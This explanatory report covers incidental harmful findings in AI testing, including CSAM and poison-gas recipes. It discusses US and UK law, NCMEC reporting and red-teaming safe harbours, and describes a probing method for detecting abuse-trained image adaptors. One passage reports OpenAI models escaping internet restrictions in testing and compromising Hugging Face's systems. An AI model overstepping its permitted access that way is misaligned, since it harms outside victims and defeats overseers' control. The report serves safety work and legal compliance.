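# Handling harmful AI outputs found by accident during evaluation and other testing

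## What counts as an incidental finding and what it requires

People who build and test artificial intelligence systems occasionally come across illegal, dangerous or forbidden material that their work was not designed to look for. This is called an incidental finding. It can happen during evaluation, meaning planned tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, or during routine work such as checking labels, fixing bugs or reading logs. For example, someone might find a sexual image of a child in a batch of test pictures, or a log that shows a model breaking into another company's server. The harmful thing may be a model's output, an action it took, or something that was already in the training data.

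The term comes from medicine. The Bioethics Commission's *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by a panel that advised the US president, defines incidental findings as results outside the original purpose of a test. It opens with a medical student who volunteered for a brain scan in a memory study. The researcher noticed a mass, and the student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. *So rare we need to hunt for them*, an article on research ethics, adds the condition that nobody was searching for the result. In a study of cystic fibrosis, a mutation in the gene behind that disease is a research finding. A mutation in a cancer gene is incidental if the researchers stumble on it, but "secondary" if they also chose to look for it.

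Both conditions help to separate an incidental finding from the intended result of red teaming, which is deliberate testing that tries to make a system fail or produce prohibited output. The distinction depends on what the particular test was meant to find. If a tester tries to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot and succeeds, that is the intended result. If the same chatbot replies with a sexualised description of a child, that is an incidental finding, even though it came up during red teaming.

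Open-ended testing makes it harder to tell incidental findings from deliberate ones. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends that testers explore and document any problematic content before they are given a list of harms. A hateful output found this way is hardly incidental. It resembles what the Bioethics Commission, writing about medicine, calls a "discovery finding", the result of a broad test meant to reveal anything of interest. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a harder case, because the law limits what testers may set out to make. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that takes reports of such images, warns the public that actively seeking them out is illegal even for someone who means to report them. Someone who came across an image by accident may therefore be in a very different legal position from someone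 who went looking for the same image.

### Who makes these findings

Harmful outputs can come from benign use as well as from attacks, according to Microsoft's guide. Engineers come across them while debugging. Annotators also come across them. They label, rate or transcribe material that companies use to train or check a model, and may see thousands of items they did not choose.

Evaluators may work for the developer or for an independent body, and some now work inside the developer's offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe giving outside evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, and they expect these evaluators to encounter sensitive information, "sometimes incidentally". Other outside researchers usually see only what any customer can see. Whether a company will accept their report can depend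 on which systems and kinds of finding its reporting programme covers.

The Home Office's *Criminal investigations* (2025) covers a close parallel. It tells British immigration investigators what to do if they find indecent images while searching a seized phone for another reason. According to the guidance, this is unlikely in any one enquiry, but digital work has made it more likely and the consequences can be severe. These officers are not trained in sexual offences, and the guidance forbids them to investigate what they have found. Most engineers are in a similar position, but they usually have no such guidance to follow.

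### An afternoon of captions

Suppose an engineer is checking captions at a company with an image generator. The generator has drawn 400 pictures from harmless prompts, a second model has captioned them, and she marks whether each caption fits. One picture, drawn from a prompt about a beach holiday, seems to show the sexual abuse of a child, though she cannot be sure of the person's age. The caption under a picture of a kitchen includes what look like working instructions for making a poisonous gas. Another picture shows two adults having sex. That picture is lawful where she works, but company policy forbids the generator to produce it.

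Her checking tool has already copied all three rows, including the pictures, into a spreadsheet that eleven colleagues can open, and a backup runs at six. She has a manager and a channel for bug reports, but nobody has told her how to handle outputs like these. May she take a screenshot? Should she delete the rows before the backup runs, or would that destroy evidence? Should she report all three through the bug channel?

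### Four kinds of finding

If she has read it correctly, the beach picture is illegal to possess. The Home Office explains that in England and Wales it is an offence to make, show or possess an indecent photograph of a child, including a "pseudo-photograph", an image made to look like a photograph. CEOP Education's *What to do if you come across child sexual abuse material*, advice from a British child protection body, counts AI-generated images as CSAM. Testers routinely take screenshots of faults, and keeping evidence is normally good practice, but taking a screenshot of CSAM may itself be an offence. The CSA Centre, a British centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, tells professionals not to copy, save or forward such images and to show them to nobody but the police.

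The main danger with the gas recipe is that it could spread. One copy in a locked store does little harm, and a specialist will need the exact wording to judge whether the recipe would work. British law on obscene articles draws a similar line. The Home Office notes that the Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it an offence to publish such an article, which includes lending, showing or transmitting it, but not simply to possess one. This is only an analogy, and whether someone may lawfully hold a given set of weapon instructions depends on the text and the country. But the practical risk is similar, because an engineer who pastes the recipe into a team chat to ask whether it is real has circulated it.

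Some content breaks only company policy, and policies differ. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts responses that encourage consensual sex acts as acceptable, while Microsoft's guide lists sexual content among potentially harmful outputs. The picture of the two adults might therefore be a fault at one company and an ordinary output at another. If it is a fault, a normal bug report is usually enough and can include a screenshot, and nobody needs to notify an outside authority.

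The fourth kind of incidental finding is an action that harms someone outside the test. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI models that got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike an image, an intrusion continues while people decide what to do about it, and its victim may not know. The finder therefore has to think first about halting the system and warning the victim. The advice on evidence is to keep every log, which is the reverse of the advice for CSAM. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which Charnock and colleagues list among the investigation's limits.

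### The decisions in order

Whatever the kind of finding, the finder faces roughly the same decisions: stop, limit access, record without needless copying, classify, report, escalate, and confirm that someone acted. The order matters most at the start, because the finder can create new copies or destroy the only record in the first few minutes.

Stopping means that the finder stops looking and, if a model is acting on the outside world, stops the model. It also means not trying to reproduce the fault, even though a bug that engineers cannot reproduce is hard to fix. Anyone who reruns the beach prompt, now knowing what it may produce, risks making a second illegal image, this time on purpose. Stopping also protects the finder, since the Home Office warns that exposure to such material can be traumatic. CEOP Education suggests that finders talk to a workplace wellbeing lead or a confidential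 helpline.

The next step is to keep everyone else away from the material. In AI work this usually means quarantining it so that nobody views it further, copies it or trains a model on it. CEOP Education gives conflicting advice for two situations. It tells a member of the public who finds CSAM online to note the web address, delete the material and report it. If the CSAM is on a work device, it says to change nothing, call the police and, where feasible, lock the device away. The second situation seems closer to the engineer's, but her three rows are on a server, in a shared spreadsheet and soon in a backup, rather than on a single device that can be locked away. Withdrawing her colleagues' access would protect them without erasing anything, but she may not have the rights to do it, and it would not stop the backup.

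Jisc, which provides network services to British universities, says authorised staff should do the minimum necessary to secure evidence or remove material from view. It also asks for strict confidentiality, partly because people have made malicious allegations against innocent colleagues.

Routine practice conflicts with the law most directly at the recording step. Microsoft suggests that red teamers log the date, the input prompt, a unique identifier if there is one, and "a description or screenshot of the output". It recommends a shared spreadsheet so testers can learn from each other's examples, and regular reports to stakeholders with a link to the raw data. This is sensible for the picture of the two adults, but for CSAM it would mean copying and distributing the image. Microsoft's guide warns that its recommendations do not suit every scenario, and its list already includes most of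 what a safer record needs: the date, the identifier and a description in words, without the screenshot. If the finding is a recipe, the prompt also needs some care, because a prompt that reliably draws out dangerous instructions is nearly as useful to a stranger as the instructions themselves.

Classification comes after these steps because it takes judgement that the finder may lack. *AILuminate* tells its annotators to judge responses strictly by policy, whatever their personal views, to lean towards "benign" when a response is ambiguous, and to flag borderline cases for further review. Leaning towards benign makes sense for scoring a benchmark, where overzealous marking would skew the results, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether a picture is lawful, because a wrong "benign" leaves the picture in the shared file. The Home Office tells officers who are unsure to discuss the material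 with a line manager and "under no circumstances" to forward it, which implies discussing the picture without sending it.

Reporting a finding means notifying whoever is responsible for receiving it. For CSAM, companies must also report illegal material found in testing to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, or to the relevant authority in other countries. Escalating a finding means passing it to someone with the authority to act on it, which matters when the first recipient cannot or does not act. Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation route for embedded evaluators. A named senior employee is formally accountable for the company's response, serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious matters go to a government body when the other routes have failed. The proposal is for evaluators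 who have negotiated terms in advance, whereas an annotator on an hourly contract may have nobody to escalate to above a shift supervisor.

The last step, making sure someone reads the report and acts on it, is the easiest to forget. If nobody reads it, the picture stays where it was. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and then report their progress. Individuals sometimes have to choose between staying anonymous and learning the outcome. The Internet Watch Foundation accepts anonymous reports, but according to CEOP Education, only people who leave an email address can find out what happened to theirs.

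### Planning before the test

An engineer who has an hour before the next backup will struggle to work out a response from scratch. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual exploitation, warns in its July 2026 briefing *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that testing may produce or surface reportable content even when nobody seeks it. It advises companies to establish policies, procedures and reporting pathways in advance, partly because teams that know the procedure can carry out tests "with greater clarity and confidence".

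The Bioethics Commission's *Researcher Primer* (2014), written for medical research, calls an incidental finding "anticipatable" if people know that a test can turn it up, however rarely. Researchers have an ethical duty to plan for such findings. For findings that nobody could have foreseen, they should still plan by general type and know which experts they would consult. By that standard, an illegal image is now an anticipatable finding for a company that tests an image generator.

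Some of the medical advice does not apply here, because much of it concerns whether a patient wants to know, and a child in an abusive image has no comparable choice about a company's reporting duties. The Tech Coalition's advice covers only child sexual exploitation, and the briefing does not spell out what a good procedure contains. Companies may not yet follow even this advice. The Tech Coalition's short self-check for companies includes the question "Do we have clear escalation pathways for harmful outputs?" It reassures companies that answer no to any of the questions that many others are still developing these practices.

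## Illegal images produced in red teaming: United States law and the industry reporting form

For an engineer in the United States, the beach picture is first a matter of criminal law and then of company procedure. Knowingly possessing, sending or making such an image is a federal crime, with no exception for people who test AI systems. The law gives a narrow defence to someone who ends up with one or two images and promptly destroys or reports them. That limit matters a great deal because automated testing can produce thousands of outputs.

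### Which pictures the law covers

The main statute is section 2252A in title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It keeps the older term "child pornography", which section 2256, in the chapter of the U.S. Code on *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), defines. A sexually explicit picture can meet the definition in three ways:

- its production involved a real minor;
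- it is a computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor;
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

"Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would take the picture for one of a real child, which leaves out drawings and cartoons.

A photorealistic output can therefore meet the definition even if the child never existed. Section 2252A gives defendants a defence to most of its charges if nobody used an actual minor to produce the image, unless the image shows an identifiable minor. The defendant must give notice of this defence at least 14 days before trial. It isn't obvious how a tester would prove that no actual minor was used. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) says that many generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training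 data contained pictures of real abuse. A prosecutor might argue that such a model "used" those children, and the section does not settle whether that counts.

Section 1466A, the child obscenity statute, expressly does not require that the child exist, as Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had predicted that prosecutors would turn to this little-used law because they would not have to prove to a jury that a photorealistic child is real. They do have to prove that the picture is obscene, which roughly means patently offensive by community standards and without serious value.

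### What a tester could face

These are the charges most relevant to a tester, with the prison terms for someone who has no relevant earlier conviction.

| What the person knowingly does | Section | Prison term | Defence for fewer than three images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possesses CSAM, or opens it in order to view it | 2252A(a)(5) | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 | Yes |
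| Receives or distributes CSAM | 2252A(a)(2) | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Copies CSAM for distribution | 2252A(a)(3) | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Distributes an altered picture of an identifiable child, or makes one in order to distribute it | 2252A(a)(7) | Up to 15 years | No |
| Produces, receives or distributes an obscene picture of a child, real or invented | 1466A(a) | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Possesses an obscene picture of a child, real or invented | 1466A(b) | As for possession of CSAM | Yes |

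Every offence in the table requires knowledge. An engineer whose prompt about a beach holiday produces an illegal image has not knowingly made or received it. Once she recognises what the image shows, her position changes. If she leaves it in the shared spreadsheet, she can hardly claim not to know it is there. If she posts it in the team chat to ask for a second opinion, she may have distributed it, which carries a minimum sentence of five years.

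Someone who deliberately tries to obtain such an image is in a much worse legal position. If the model is on a remote server and the attempt succeeds, the tester has arguably received the image knowingly as well as produced it. A failed attempt is also risky, because section 2252A punishes attempts as severely as completed offences. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) says that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States "regardless of intent or success". The paper is right about success, but its claim about intent goes further than the statute, which requires knowledge for every offence.

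### The defence for one or two images

An affirmative defence does not stop a prosecutor from bringing a charge. The defendant raises it in court and has to support it. Under section 2252A(d), the defendant must satisfy all of these conditions:

1. The charge is possession, or access with intent to view, under subsection (a)(5).
2. The defendant possessed fewer than three images.
3. The defendant acted promptly and in good faith.
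4. The defendant did not keep any image, or let anyone except a law enforcement agency see an image or a copy of one.
5. The defendant either took reasonable steps to destroy each image, or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to each image.

A tester could easily break the fourth condition by accident. It has no exception for managers, company lawyers or child safety specialists, so she could lose her defence by asking a colleague to look at the picture. She can still describe the picture to colleagues in words.

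Deletion, which the fifth condition allows, is probably the quickest way for an individual to protect herself, but it may leave her employer with nothing to send with its report. The condition also refers to "a law enforcement agency", but NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation, and the subsection does not specify whether a report to NCMEC alone is enough. Section 1466A, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), has a very similar defence, also for fewer than three images.

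### One picture, then fifty

The engineer with the captions has one illegal picture, which is also in the shared spreadsheet and will soon be in the backup. The statute does not explicitly state whether those three copies count as three images. It sets its limit in "images" and separately restricts access to "any image or copy thereof", which suggests that duplicates do not add to the count.

If she leaves the spreadsheet open to her colleagues after recognising the picture, a prosecutor could argue that she allowed them access. The safest order is probably to block everyone's access to the spreadsheet, then describe what she saw, in words, to whoever handles such findings and ask them to deal with the backup. If the picture is then promptly destroyed or handed to the police, she has a good claim to the defence. A prosecutor also seems to have little reason to charge her, though the risk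 would be greater if she did nothing for a week.

Suppose an automated run sends thousands of innocuous prompts overnight and a classifier flags fifty pictures as likely CSAM. An engineer opens a few, sees that the classifier is right, and reports all fifty within ten minutes. Despite her prompt report, she falls outside the defence if she knowingly possessed three or more. Deleting forty-eight of them would not clearly help, since the condition concerns how many she possessed.

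She can also argue that she did not know what the files were until she looked, which gives her a reason to look at as few as possible and to quarantine the whole batch based on the classifier's warning. She may be able to show that no actual child was involved in making them, but that is not a defense to a charge under section 1466A. Beyond that, she depends on the protection her employer has when it reports and on a prosecutor's good sense. As with the beach prompt, she should not repeat the run.

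### What the company must report and keep

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report an apparent offence to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after obtaining actual knowledge of it. The same chapter defines a provider as an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. A company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public probably qualifies, but a university laboratory or a small evaluation firm may not. The Tech Coalition's statement that companies must report illegal material found in red teaming does not make this distinction. An organisation unsure whether it is a provider must still consider the criminal law, which gives it a reason to report anyway.

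A completed report also counts as a request to preserve the reported material for one year, according to PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a summary of the section. The company must store the files securely and limit access to them. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users. The REPORT Act introduced the one-year period in May 2024. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that police had struggled to pursue cases under the previous, shorter period.

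The individual defence in section 2252A(d) requires the tester not to keep the image, while the company has to keep it for a year. Section 2258B, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, resolves most of this conflict. It limits civil claims and criminal charges against a provider, including its employees and agents, that arise from its reporting or preservation duties, with exceptions for misconduct. For a batch of fifty images, this is much more useful than the individual defence. But it covers reporting and storing the images, and the engineer may also need protection for having generated them.

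The law does not require companies to search everything on their services, and the duty to report begins only when a company has actual knowledge. A company that never looks closely at its test outputs may therefore never have to report, while a more careful competitor takes on legal risk and storage costs.

### Private possession and the Anderegg case

In a recent case, prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene pictures of children. He allegedly made the pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sent some to a teenage boy on Instagram. Prosecutors also charged him under another law with transferring obscene material to a minor. They did not allege that any of the pictures showed a real child.

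In February 2025 the district court dismissed the possession charge and let the other three proceed. Pfefferkorn traces the court's reasoning through three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) established a right to possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) held that this right does not cover abuse images of real children. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) held that the First Amendment protects "virtual" images made without any real child. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, and that investigators could not easily tell them from real ones. The district court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected essentially the same arguments in 2002.

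The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) acknowledges that generated pictures are now virtually indistinguishable from those of real abuse, and that this complicates the lines the Supreme Court drew. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) reports that the panel was unanimous and that its ruling concerns possession at home of images that do not depict a particular child. According to Clubic's French news article *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles sans tomber sous le coup*, Judges Lee and Kolar asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the boundary if a suitable case arose.

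That case could be this one, which the government could still take to the Supreme Court, as Clubic noted in early September. The deadline is normally 90 days after judgment, here 23 November 2026, unless a rehearing request or an extension moves it.

The ruling gives testers little protection even if it is upheld, because a company's server is not a home. Testing an image generator also means producing images and usually sharing them, and the production and distribution charges still stand. An independent researcher who runs a model on her own computer at home is closest to Anderegg's situation, but she too could face a production charge.

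The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because Seaton's case concerns receiving images and the other concerns possessing them at home. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

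### A separate form for test results

A company that finds fifty illegal images after an overnight red-teaming run has good reason to report them, but an ordinary CyberTipline report is meant to help police find an offender and a child. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, lists what a good report contains: the suspect's account, email address and phone number, any clues to the victim's identity, the files and prompts, the location, and the order of events, including repeated attempts.

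If a company fills in those fields truthfully for a test, it lists its own employee as the suspect and its own office as the location. A log of several hundred prompts, each slightly different from the last, looks like the work of a determined offender. Investigators could waste days on it, or look for a victim who does not exist.

The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a separate template that its model-building members created for this purpose. Members use it to tell NCMEC that the content came from controlled testing and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that NCMEC and the police can judge how urgently to treat the report. A second template covers AI-generated CSAM more generally and records prompts, outputs and any sharing across platforms. NCMEC is updating the CyberTipline to accept more structured information about AI-generated abuse, and the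 Tech Coalition says its work is informing those changes. Of the 57 members that answered its annual survey, 25 reported using red teaming.

A model might produce an atypical image, such as a recognisable likeness of a real child or something close to a photograph from its training data. There may well be a victim in such a case, and NCMEC could give the report too low a priority if it looks like routine test output. The company would have to make very clear in the report that the image is an exception.

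The template also does not give anyone immunity. A company that explains the testing context puts on record that its staff were probing the model when it produced illegal images. That record is harmless if they were testing something else, but it could create legal risk if they were testing whether the model would make CSAM.

The same confusion can arise in published statistics. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* asks companies to say how much material they found in training data and to count material from red teaming separately. Otherwise a company that starts testing more thoroughly will appear to have a growing problem among its users. The Tech Coalition's July 2026 briefing on red teaming gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of 50 per cent in 1,000 attempts but 0.005 per cent in 10 million. The Tech Coalition also worries that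 critics who look only at totals will discourage companies from testing. Its members have an interest in avoiding large published totals, but the point about rates is correct.

### The argument over a safe harbour

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that it is illegal to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated", and that this makes safeguards harder to test. Its description of the law is blunter than the statutes, and the Anderegg ruling and the defences in section 2252A complicate it a little. It is still a sensible working rule for a company, because none of those exceptions would reliably protect an employee who set out to produce such images.

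Legal risk seems to hold back testing. Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a July 2025 Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM, told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools to detect child abuse material, said his organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn relies on partners with authority to store and review CSAM, so when one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to tell them why. Both accounts come from people who want the law to change, but Rust-Smith is describing work Thorn has chosen not to do.

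The Stanford report recommends a federal safe harbour, a law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a tightly drawn one. There are weaker alternatives:

- The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law.
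- The president could issue an executive order, but a successor could revoke it, and a Justice Department policy has the same weakness.
- Each company could negotiate its own agreement with the department, which would not work for a whole industry.

The most serious objection is that offenders could pose as safety researchers to make abuse images legally. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to people employed by or under contract to a particular company. That would make the pretence much harder, but it would also exclude independent researchers who test a company's model without its agreement, and whose findings may be the ones the company least wants to hear. She has also heard the political objection in Congress that safer red teaming would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. This argument is weak because children benefit if the models become harder to misuse.

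OpenAI's 2026 proposals call for safe harbours in state law and for clear federal protection for good-faith red teaming with images, in collaboration with the Justice Department. They exclude "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct", but producing these images is itself unlawful unless the safe harbour says otherwise, so a statute would have to list the permitted acts. OpenAI also wants states to make clear that attempts to generate CSAM are crimes even when a model refuses, partly so that the police can act against offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards". Red teamers also repeatedly test safeguards, so a state that adopted this proposal without the safe harbour would increase their legal risk.

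By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to figures that OpenAI takes from the campaign group Enough Abuse, and more than half of those laws dated from 2024 and 2025. Some states, including Arkansas, have an exception for adversarial testing in their possession laws, but Mithani points out that such exceptions give no protection against federal charges. OpenAI has backed a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which would protect companies that report, detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content.

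Congress does not appear to have passed a safe harbour by early October 2026. In July the Tech Coalition was still urging policymakers to create a legal environment that allows robust testing. Britain, by contrast, has a defence for testers whom the government authorises.

### Testing without making the images

Until the law changes, testers have to assess models without producing the images. One approach is to test a model's lawful abilities separately. Thorn believes that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two. Removing one of these kinds of image from the training data may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in early results, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after about 94 per cent of the pictures of children had been removed from its training data.

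Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to check a model without generating any images. They studied LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise an existing image generator in a style or subject. Hobbyists share huge numbers of them on sites such as CivitAI, and offenders use them to build models that produce CSAM, sometimes of a particular child. A site that hosts adaptors needs to know which ones are dangerous, but it cannot lawfully test them by trying to generate CSAM.

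Their method, Gaussian probing, uses the way these generators work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. The researchers attach an adaptor to its base model, feed in random noise with no prompt, and record the activity in some of the model's internal layers at each step. They never convert the result into an image. They then average the recordings over all the steps and over many samples of noise:

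Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is one of m noise samples, and Hₜ is the internal activity at step t of T. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers that describes how the adaptor changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors of known origin, learns which patterns are associated with harmful material. Not converting the result into an image may also matter legally. Section 2256 counts stored data as a visual depiction if someone can convert it into an image, and an average of internal activity is very different from such data.

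The researchers first tested the method on legal material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on innocuous pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used the adaptors' weights (the numbers stored in the file) directly. Both worked well. In some tests the weight-based classifier did better on datasets it had not been trained on, but it was partly detecting traces of the particular datasets.

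In a second test, on adaptors from CivitAI, the pornographic adaptors tended to make larger changes to the base model. A classifier could therefore do well by measuring only the size of the changes, and an offender could defeat it by rescaling the adaptor. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful adaptor above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the adaptors lowered the weight-based classifier's score from 0.920 to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing went from 0.924 to 0.943.

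The researchers tested the method on CSAM adaptors held by organisations with authority to have them, and did not handle any of the underlying images. The method flagged all of these adaptors: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of innocuous adaptors on the first two models and 4.21 per cent on FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing limits allowed only four noise samples per adaptor instead of 512. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of pornographic adaptors, though some of these may not be mistakes, since their makers could have included CSAM in the training data.

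At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a perfect score on 18 examples does not rule out a method that misses about 15 per cent of such adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they have shown that the groups are separable in their data, which is a smaller claim than near-perfect detection in use. There would also be many false alarms. CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a month, and an error rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 wrong flags for every 100,000 files. Somebody would have to review the flagged files, also without generating anything from them.

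The method also detects only whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM, which is less than a developer usually needs to know. It does not cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several harmless adaptors or merge models, and the researchers have not tested it on a developer's own base model. The generator that produced the beach picture may never have had this specialised training, and Gaussian probing has not been shown to predict when a model like that will produce an illegal image from an innocent prompt.

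## The United Kingdom's defence for authorised testers

A tester in England who deliberately makes an image generator produce child sexual abuse images risks prosecution, even if she is trying to make the generator safer. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. There is no sign that anyone can use the defence yet, and it is not designed for people who come across an illegal image while testing something else. They depend on older defences in the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988.

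### What ministers can authorise

Under section 111, a Secretary of State (a senior minister) can make regulations that protect authorised people who test technology for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether somebody has made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as a charity might with a model that offenders have trained on abuse images. The other is to check whether the technology can create such material, as a developer might with a general-purpose image generator before release. The protection can cover anything done "in the course of, or in connection with" the testing, which presumably includes storing the results and showing them to a colleague.

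Section 112 lists the offences. In England and Wales they are:

| Material | Acts that the defence can cover |
|---|---|
| Photographs and photorealistic images of child sexual abuse | Making, showing, distributing or possessing them |
| Drawings and other non-photographic sexual images of children | Possessing them |
| Tools made or adapted to create either kind of image | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying them |
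| Guides to abusing children sexually | Possessing them |
| Extreme pornography, such as sex with animals | Possessing it |
| Pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing or publishing it |
| Intimate images of adults without their consent | Sharing them, creating fake ones or asking someone else to |
| Obscene or indecent material generally | Publishing obscene articles or sending indecent messages over a public network |

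Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. The English list omits some of the Act's new offences, including possession of pornography in which an adult pretends to be under 16, so a tester could have permission to produce one kind of illegal image but not another that the same prompt might yield. The list also includes no weapons offences, so it would not help an engineer who finds a recipe for poisonous gas. Ministers can amend the list if both Houses of Parliament approve.

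The Act does not limit who can receive an authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the press release that announced the plan, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Officials could also do the testing themselves. Independent researchers, whom some American proposals for a safe harbour would exclude, are eligible too, but they would have to persuade a minister to authorise them.

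The Act contains no safety rules for the testing. Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the minister set them, and may allow the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. Until the government publishes the conditions, a company cannot tell whether it could meet them with its existing servers and staff.

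Regulations can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable only by a fine, whereas making CSAM can carry ten years in prison. The regulations would determine whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence.

### How the clause widened

The bill already contained a narrower power, in clause 63(5) to (8). According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), this power would have let ministers authorise tests, and the retention of information obtained from them, to investigate child sexual abuse image generators. The minister or a person named in regulations could have carried out the tests.

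The government replaced this in November 2025. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the new version adds extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other child sexual abuse material, such as advice on grooming. The last of these matters for chatbots, which can produce illegal text without producing images. The new version also moves the choice of testers out of the regulations, so that ministers can add a tester without going back to Parliament.

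The government's main reason was that developers were "legally blocked" from testing, or faced significant legal risk, and so could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. It also pointed to figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page that may hold many images, and the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. But the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The case for testing doesn't depend much on these figures, because a developer needs to know what its model can do whether the totals rise or fall.

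### Concerns about the defence

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the amendments to the House of Lords later that month. He told peers that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, and promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, spoke mainly about other members' amendments on chatbots. She welcomed the bill's measures but asked how easily they could keep pace with the technology. Hanson had partly answered this in his opening speech by saying that ministers would be able to update the list of offences. However, only another Act could change the two purposes of testing.

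A second concern is that Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. Both Houses must approve the regulations, because these create a defence to serious crimes and may create new offences, but the UK government describes individual authorisations as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It argues that testers will change over time and that delays could leave a gap in testing. Bypassing a vote is reasonable for technical conditions, but it means that ministers could permit a company to produce CSAM without any public debate about that company.

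Outside Parliament, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The defence removes an obstacle for companies that want to test, but it doesn't require any company to do so.

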